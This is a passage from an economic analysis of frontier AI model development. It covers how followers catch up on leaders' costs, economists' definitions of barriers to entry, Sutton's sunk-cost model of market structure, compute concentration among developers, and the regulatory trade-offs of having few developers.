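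Most of the followers' savings depend on leaders releasing their best models. If leaders kept those models for their own use, followers could not distil them or study their behaviour, and might not know what had become possible. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that secrecy could slow followers substantially, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as the field shared some of its progress.

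In the numerical example, if all algorithmic progress is shared, repeating the $100 million model costs $10 million after 19 months. If followers could use only enough of that progress to halve the computing needed every 16 months instead of every eight, they would wait 30 months. With no new algorithms, cheaper chips alone would take nearly six years to cut the cost that far.

Complete secrecy is unlikely, because employees change jobs and several followers publish their own discoveries. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded would also remain available. But followers would have to explore more themselves if they could learn less from the leaders. In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 ideas to test, this would raise the cost of the same model from $500 million to as much as $2 billion.

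## Who can enter frontier development

People often conclude from the rising cost of the newest models that only a handful of companies can build them. This is a claim about barriers to entry. Economists disagree about what a barrier is, and a high training cost is clearly a barrier under only one of the two main definitions.

### Two meanings of a barrier to entry

McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement over what counts as a barrier to the economists Joe Bain and George Stigler. Bain defined a barrier in 1956 as any advantage that lets established firms keep prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms. Stigler argued in 1968 that the word should cover only costs that newcomers bear and established firms do not. Suppose a frontier model costs $3 billion for any company to train, including OpenAI. The $3 billion is not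 a barrier by Stigler's definition, even if no other company can raise it, but it is one by Bain's if it lets OpenAI earn high profits without attracting new competitors.

Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, uses a simple model to show how a development cost that is the same for every firm can protect an incumbent. With his model scaled to dollars, a monopolist would earn $25 billion before development costs. Two competing firms would cut prices and earn $11.1 billion each, and three would earn $6.25 billion each. If development costs $12 billion, the monopolist makes a $13 billion profit, but a second firm would lose $0.9 billion by entering. If development costs $5 billion, three firms can stay in business. A newcomer's decision to enter depends only on its own cost, not on what the incumbent once paid, which is why Schmalensee finds Bain's definition more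 useful for competition policy.

AI developers face some barriers in Stigler's sense too. Lenders want a supplier to guarantee loans to a company with few customers, and a newcomer has to pay experienced researchers extra to leave an established laboratory. Newcomers also find more websites closed to crawlers than the leaders once did. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. But a newcomer can skip many of the experiments that the leaders paid for. It is therefore unclear whether a newcomer pays more or less than the leaders did for the same model, though it probably pays less if it accepts being a few months behind.

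### The argument that only a few can compete

The usual case for concentration has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reaching the frontier takes spending on a very large scale.
2. This spending is fixed, meaning that it doesn't depend on the number of customers, and sunk.
3. A model earns money only until a better one supersedes it.
4. Capital, chips and power go first to companies that are already large.
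5. Therefore only a few companies can compete at the frontier.

The scale of training is a barrier to a company that wants to reach a new level of capability first, but a much weaker one to a company that only wants to match a model from last year. Few developers have trained models near the largest scale. In Epoch AI's historical data, a median of three notable models a year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

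Development spending is fixed, but only part of it is sunk. Schmalensee explains that if a newcomer could recover all its money on leaving, it could enter whenever prices were high and leave when they fell, so even an enormous fixed cost would not protect the incumbents. In AI, a newcomer that fails can still rent out its chips, but only while there is enough demand for them.

There is strong evidence that models age quickly. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from models no more than six months old, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) finds that developers offering the best quality for a given price keep that position for only a few months. But fast ageing hurts incumbents too, because an established developer can't keep relying on a model it paid for in 2024 and has to pay for a new one, as a newcomer does.

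Large companies get most of the capital and inputs. *Old Moats for New Models* argues that tight control of complementary assets, the other things a company needs to profit from a model, will probably concentrate the market and limit newcomers to subordinate roles. Still, chip sellers have helped finance some younger companies because they wanted another customer.

Even if all four premises were completely true, how many companies "a few" means would still depend on the size of the market.

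### When entry pays

A company can expect to recover the cost of a model if

margin × sales before obsolescence > development cost

The margin is the share of sales left after the cost of serving customers. A model that costs $3 billion to develop and has a 60% margin needs $5 billion of sales to recover that cost before it becomes obsolete. The $3 billion figure is the low end of Cisco president Jeetu Patel's estimate for training a frontier model.

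| Margin | Sales needed | Annual pace if the model lasts a year | Annual pace if it lasts six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 40% | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $15 billion |
| 20% | $15 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |

Sales of $5 billion in six months would be about 15% of what Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026. That is a lot for a company with no customers to sell before the next model comes out.

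A newcomer also has to allow for failure. If it has a one-in-four chance of producing a competitive model, it must expect a success to bring in $20 billion in sales to justify spending $3 billion. If it could recover $1 billion after a failure by renting out its machines, $15 billion in sales would be enough. McAfee and Mialon point out that sunk costs and uncertainty together give companies a reason to wait until they know more about the market. In AI, waiting also carries a risk, because the model a company planned may be out of date by the time the market is clearer.

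Competition between the leaders also reduces the margin a newcomer can expect. Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with similar models, and that customers can switch between them easily. Economic theory predicts that sellers will then undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running the model, leaving nobody able to recover the cost of training. Narayanan and Kapur apply the same logic to the whole industry, which may invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years at a net margin of 5% would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world economy.

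They expect the developers to escape by selling products that are harder to replace than a model, such as an AI agent with information about how every team in a company works. Enterprise software companies have in this way kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. At that margin, a $3 billion model needs only $4 billion of sales to recover its cost. But a newcomer would gain little from the higher margin if customers were already tied to someone else's product. Customers can still change models fairly easily, so this kind of lock-in is mostly a future danger.

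An incumbent can also try to make entry unprofitable. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models (2025)* analyses a market in which a second developer enters only if it would win the customer and earn more than its entry cost. The incumbent can keep it out by lowering its price or by making its own model less open, but only the second lets it keep charging a monopoly price. If the entry cost is low enough, even a completely closed model doesn't prevent entry. These results come from a theoretical model that doesn't estimate how high the entry cost would have to be in practice.

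### Why a larger market may not bring more competitors

One might expect a growing market to solve the problem, since more sales should support more companies. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), gave a reason why this can fail. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, summarise the simple version of his theory in one formula:

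number of firms = √(market size ÷ sunk cost of entry)

In Sutton's model, N equal firms each get 1/N of total sales at a margin of 1/N, which shrinks as more rivals push prices down. Each firm therefore earns the market size divided by N² before sunk costs, and firms enter until that amount only just covers the sunk cost. The number of firms is then the square root of the ratio of market size to entry cost. In a $100 billion market with a $4 billion entry cost, five firms each sell $20 billion at a 20% margin and earn back their $4 billion.

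| Case | Market size | Sunk cost | Number of firms | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 | 20% |
| Market grows ninefold | $900 billion | $4 billion | 15 | 7% |
| Sunk cost also grows ninefold | $900 billion | $36 billion | 5 | 20% |
| Sunk cost grows 25-fold | $900 billion | $100 billion | 3 | 33% |

Sutton's main point is that companies partly choose their sunk costs. The price of a minimum-sized factory depends on technology, but spending on research or advertising depends on how much a company wants to beat its rivals. Once the market is large enough, a better product wins so many customers that each company raises its spending, and the others have to follow. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, this begins when the market has about three firms. By their equation, the number of firms then falls towards 2.6, no matter how large the market becomes.

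Frontier training looks like this kind of spending. A training run costing much less than $1 billion still produces a useful product, but developers spend more because customers prefer the better model. Sutton's theory therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI's growth will automatically bring in new frontier companies. It can't predict whether three or eight will survive, because the number depends on how strongly customers respond to quality.

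Korinek and Vipra apply similar reasoning to AI. As the cost of a state-of-the-art model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which pushes the industry towards a natural monopoly. Rising demand pushes the other way, and they consider it unclear whether cost or demand will grow faster. They also note that, while people want to be on the social network their friends use, ChatGPT does not become much more useful to one person when another joins. Data from users helps improve models, but they do not consider it the main source of progress. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital (2026)* simulates stronger versions of this feedback to look for the point at which a market of several competitors tips into a monopoly.

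A more serious possibility is that the leading developer's AI could help it build the next model sooner, turning a small lead into a large one. Korinek and Vipra made this argument in 2024, when AI was writing about a quarter of Google's new code. The argument has become stronger since then, though competitors can also use AI to speed up their research. A lead would keep growing only if further progress did not become too difficult.

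So far, the number of competitors has mostly risen. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight. This last count is not limited to frontier developers, because a company can be among the eight with a model that is well behind the best but costs very little to use.

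Customers have also gained. The OECD's index of quality-adjusted language model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Ford and Stern's calculations suggest that customers can keep gaining even as the number of firms falls, if quality improves faster than prices rise.

### How concentrated the computing is

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were already running. Chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by then, of which about 16 million were in use if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

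In September, Epoch AI published estimates for five developers, covering research, training and customers.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
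| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The five together had about 38% of the total, or 51% if only 12 million were running. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems such as the one behind Instagram, and other kinds of AI. So in principle, a newcomer had plenty of chips to bid for. The hypothetical developer with 25,000 accelerators would have needed less than 0.2% of the world's supply, but matching Anthropic would have taken 7%.

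This share could shrink quickly. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world total has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total between them and both grew at OpenAI's pace, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Eventually the two companies could grow only as fast as the world makes chips, and they would have to outbid nearly everyone else for the chips.

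Ownership of AI compute is concentrated in a different set of companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. As a result, even a leading developer depends on its competitors. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all suppliers, investors, customers and rivals of Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first and may learn things about its business that help them compete.

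It is hard to tell how serious this danger is. A cloud company that withheld chips from Anthropic would lose a huge customer and damage its own investment. Anthropic also has several suppliers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when Korinek and Vipra wrote, but OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon too. A start-up that relies on one supplier would have much less protection, and even a few months' delay in service could make its model obsolete.

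### What happened to companies that tried

Meta is the best evidence that money is not enough to reach the frontier. At the end of 2025 it owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented, and it had hired researchers that year on some of the industry's largest pay packages. But its Muse Wonder model, released in October 2026, scored 44 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index in November, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

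The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta. The 44 points are for the standard Muse Wonder, not the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, so its AI laboratory probably had less computing power than OpenAI and perhaps less than Anthropic. But it had far more than Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June. The firm sometimes revises its tests, so scores from different months may not be fully comparable. Even so, Meta's spending evidently did not give it the leaders' research skill within a year or so.

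xAI's history partly supports the opposite view. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 was among the top three models in a ranking based on users' votes. By the ranking's formula, the leading model would have beaten Grok-2 in only 57% of comparisons. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could contest the market. In 2025 xAI trained the largest model known to Epoch AI.

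Then, in 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 held about 300,000 H100 equivalents, roughly half of what xAI had been using. Later agreements brought the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini. xAI probably rented out the chips because Anthropic had more paying customers for them. According to Ghosts in the Machine, Musk has said that xAI's own product Grok Bot cost too much to run relative to its revenue.

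xAI has not left the market, and in May it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Its experience suggests that a very rich founder can reach the frontier quickly but may then struggle to sell enough. It also shows that a struggling entrant may recover much of its spending on chips, and in a shortage it may even make a profit on them.

Chinese developers have entered with much less money. American export controls also impose a cost on them that their American competitors don't bear, which exactly fits Stigler's definition of a barrier to entry. Companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier, helped by the leaders' published and unpublished ideas.

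Their sales are a weaker point. MiniMax spent $190 million on research compute and staff in the first nine months of 2025. At a 60% margin, it would have needed sales of $317 million to cover that. It spent $38 million on serving customers, which would imply sales of only $95 million at the same margin. Investors were paying for the chance that later models would earn more. Companies often enter a market at a loss for this reason, but they can continue only while investors are willing to fund them.

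Several well-funded American start-ups stopped competing at the frontier sooner. Inflection AI had raised $1.3 billion, more than 30 times the estimated cost of GPT-4's final training run. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier played an important part. These companies could afford one good model, but they would soon have had to pay for a larger one.

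Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the strongest counterexample, since it now competes for the lead with companies that were far richer than it was. But it started when a leading model cost a few million dollars to train, and its revenue grew as training costs rose. DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI were founded in 2023. None of these companies had to start at 2026 prices, so their success is weak evidence of what a company founded today could do.

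### Universities and governments

Public supercomputers are large enough for serious research but not for training frontier models. Isambard-AI, a British machine that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, whose arithmetic speed is close to an H100's. JUPITER, a European machine in Germany that opened the same year, has about 24,000. The table shows how long each machine would take to complete the training runs if it did nothing else, using the chip-hours given earlier for an H100 or similar chip.

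| Project | Chip-hours | Isambard-AI | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.8 million | 21 days | 5 days |
| Olmo 3, whole model family | 8.3 million | 64 days | 14 days |
| A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, like Grok 4's | 401 million | 8.4 years | 1.9 years |

Hundreds of research groups share public supercomputers, and no single project gets a whole machine for months at a time. An academic team can therefore study how models learn, or train a good open model as Swiss researchers did with Apertus, but it can't test whether a finding holds at frontier scale.

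The European Commission announced a plan in 2025 to support up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One site could complete the run in the last row within six months, which would be enough to match the 2025 frontier. However, the leading laboratories will have advanced further by the time the sites are working, and a laboratory using one would also need computing for experiments.

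Universities also struggle to keep researchers. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that 73% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, up from 21% in 2004. They suggest that more public money for university researchers, for example through America's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, could help keep some of them teaching. Shared computing of this kind helps train people, even if it never produces a frontier model.

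Unlike a start-up, a government doesn't need sales to exceed its costs. Several governments could afford a $3 billion model, and governments already spend more than that on the chip industry. The European Chips Act alone provides for €43 billion. But a national laboratory would have to match the leaders' spending every year, and voters might reasonably ask why it should when a company or an open-weight developer offers something better. A government that fears losing access to foreign models can justify the spending more easily than one that only wants cheap AI.

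### Whether concentration is harmful

Falling prices suggest that a market with three or four strong competitors may work quite well for ordinary customers. The OECD is more worried about what happens later. A company that owns chips, a cloud service, a model and office software can favour its own products and make switching difficult. If regulators wait until prices rise, the competitors who could have lowered them may be gone. Countries without their own developers would also be exposed to price increases, export controls and decisions about who may use the best models.

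Korinek and Vipra also object on political grounds. If AI becomes able to do most work, the few companies that control it would have far more power than any ordinary monopoly, including power over the governments meant to regulate them, and lower prices would do little to make up for that.

The argument for having few developers is that a regulator can supervise five companies more closely than 200. Under Epoch AI's projections for 2030, a rule with a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cover far too many models to inspect in detail, while a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover only about 11 a year. Korinek and Vipra also accept that competition can push developers to cut corners on safety, and that releasing a dangerous model openly would be a mistake even if it increased competition. They write that society might have to give up some of the benefits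 of a competitive market if the risks became severe enough.

Concentration helps oversight more when the regulator is independent. Five companies are easier to find and inspect than many, but each has more money for lobbying and is harder to punish if the economy depends on it. A small number of developers can also still race. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, spending starts to escalate when the market has only about three firms. As long as open-weight developers follow the leaders within months, a regulator that supervises only the leaders has just those months before anyone can download a similar model.

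The strongest case for accepting concentration therefore depends on followers staying well behind, which would also make the leaders more powerful. Regulators can avoid part of this trade-off by requiring inspections of the largest training runs, however many companies carry them out, while still stopping cloud companies from using their control of chips to keep new developers out.
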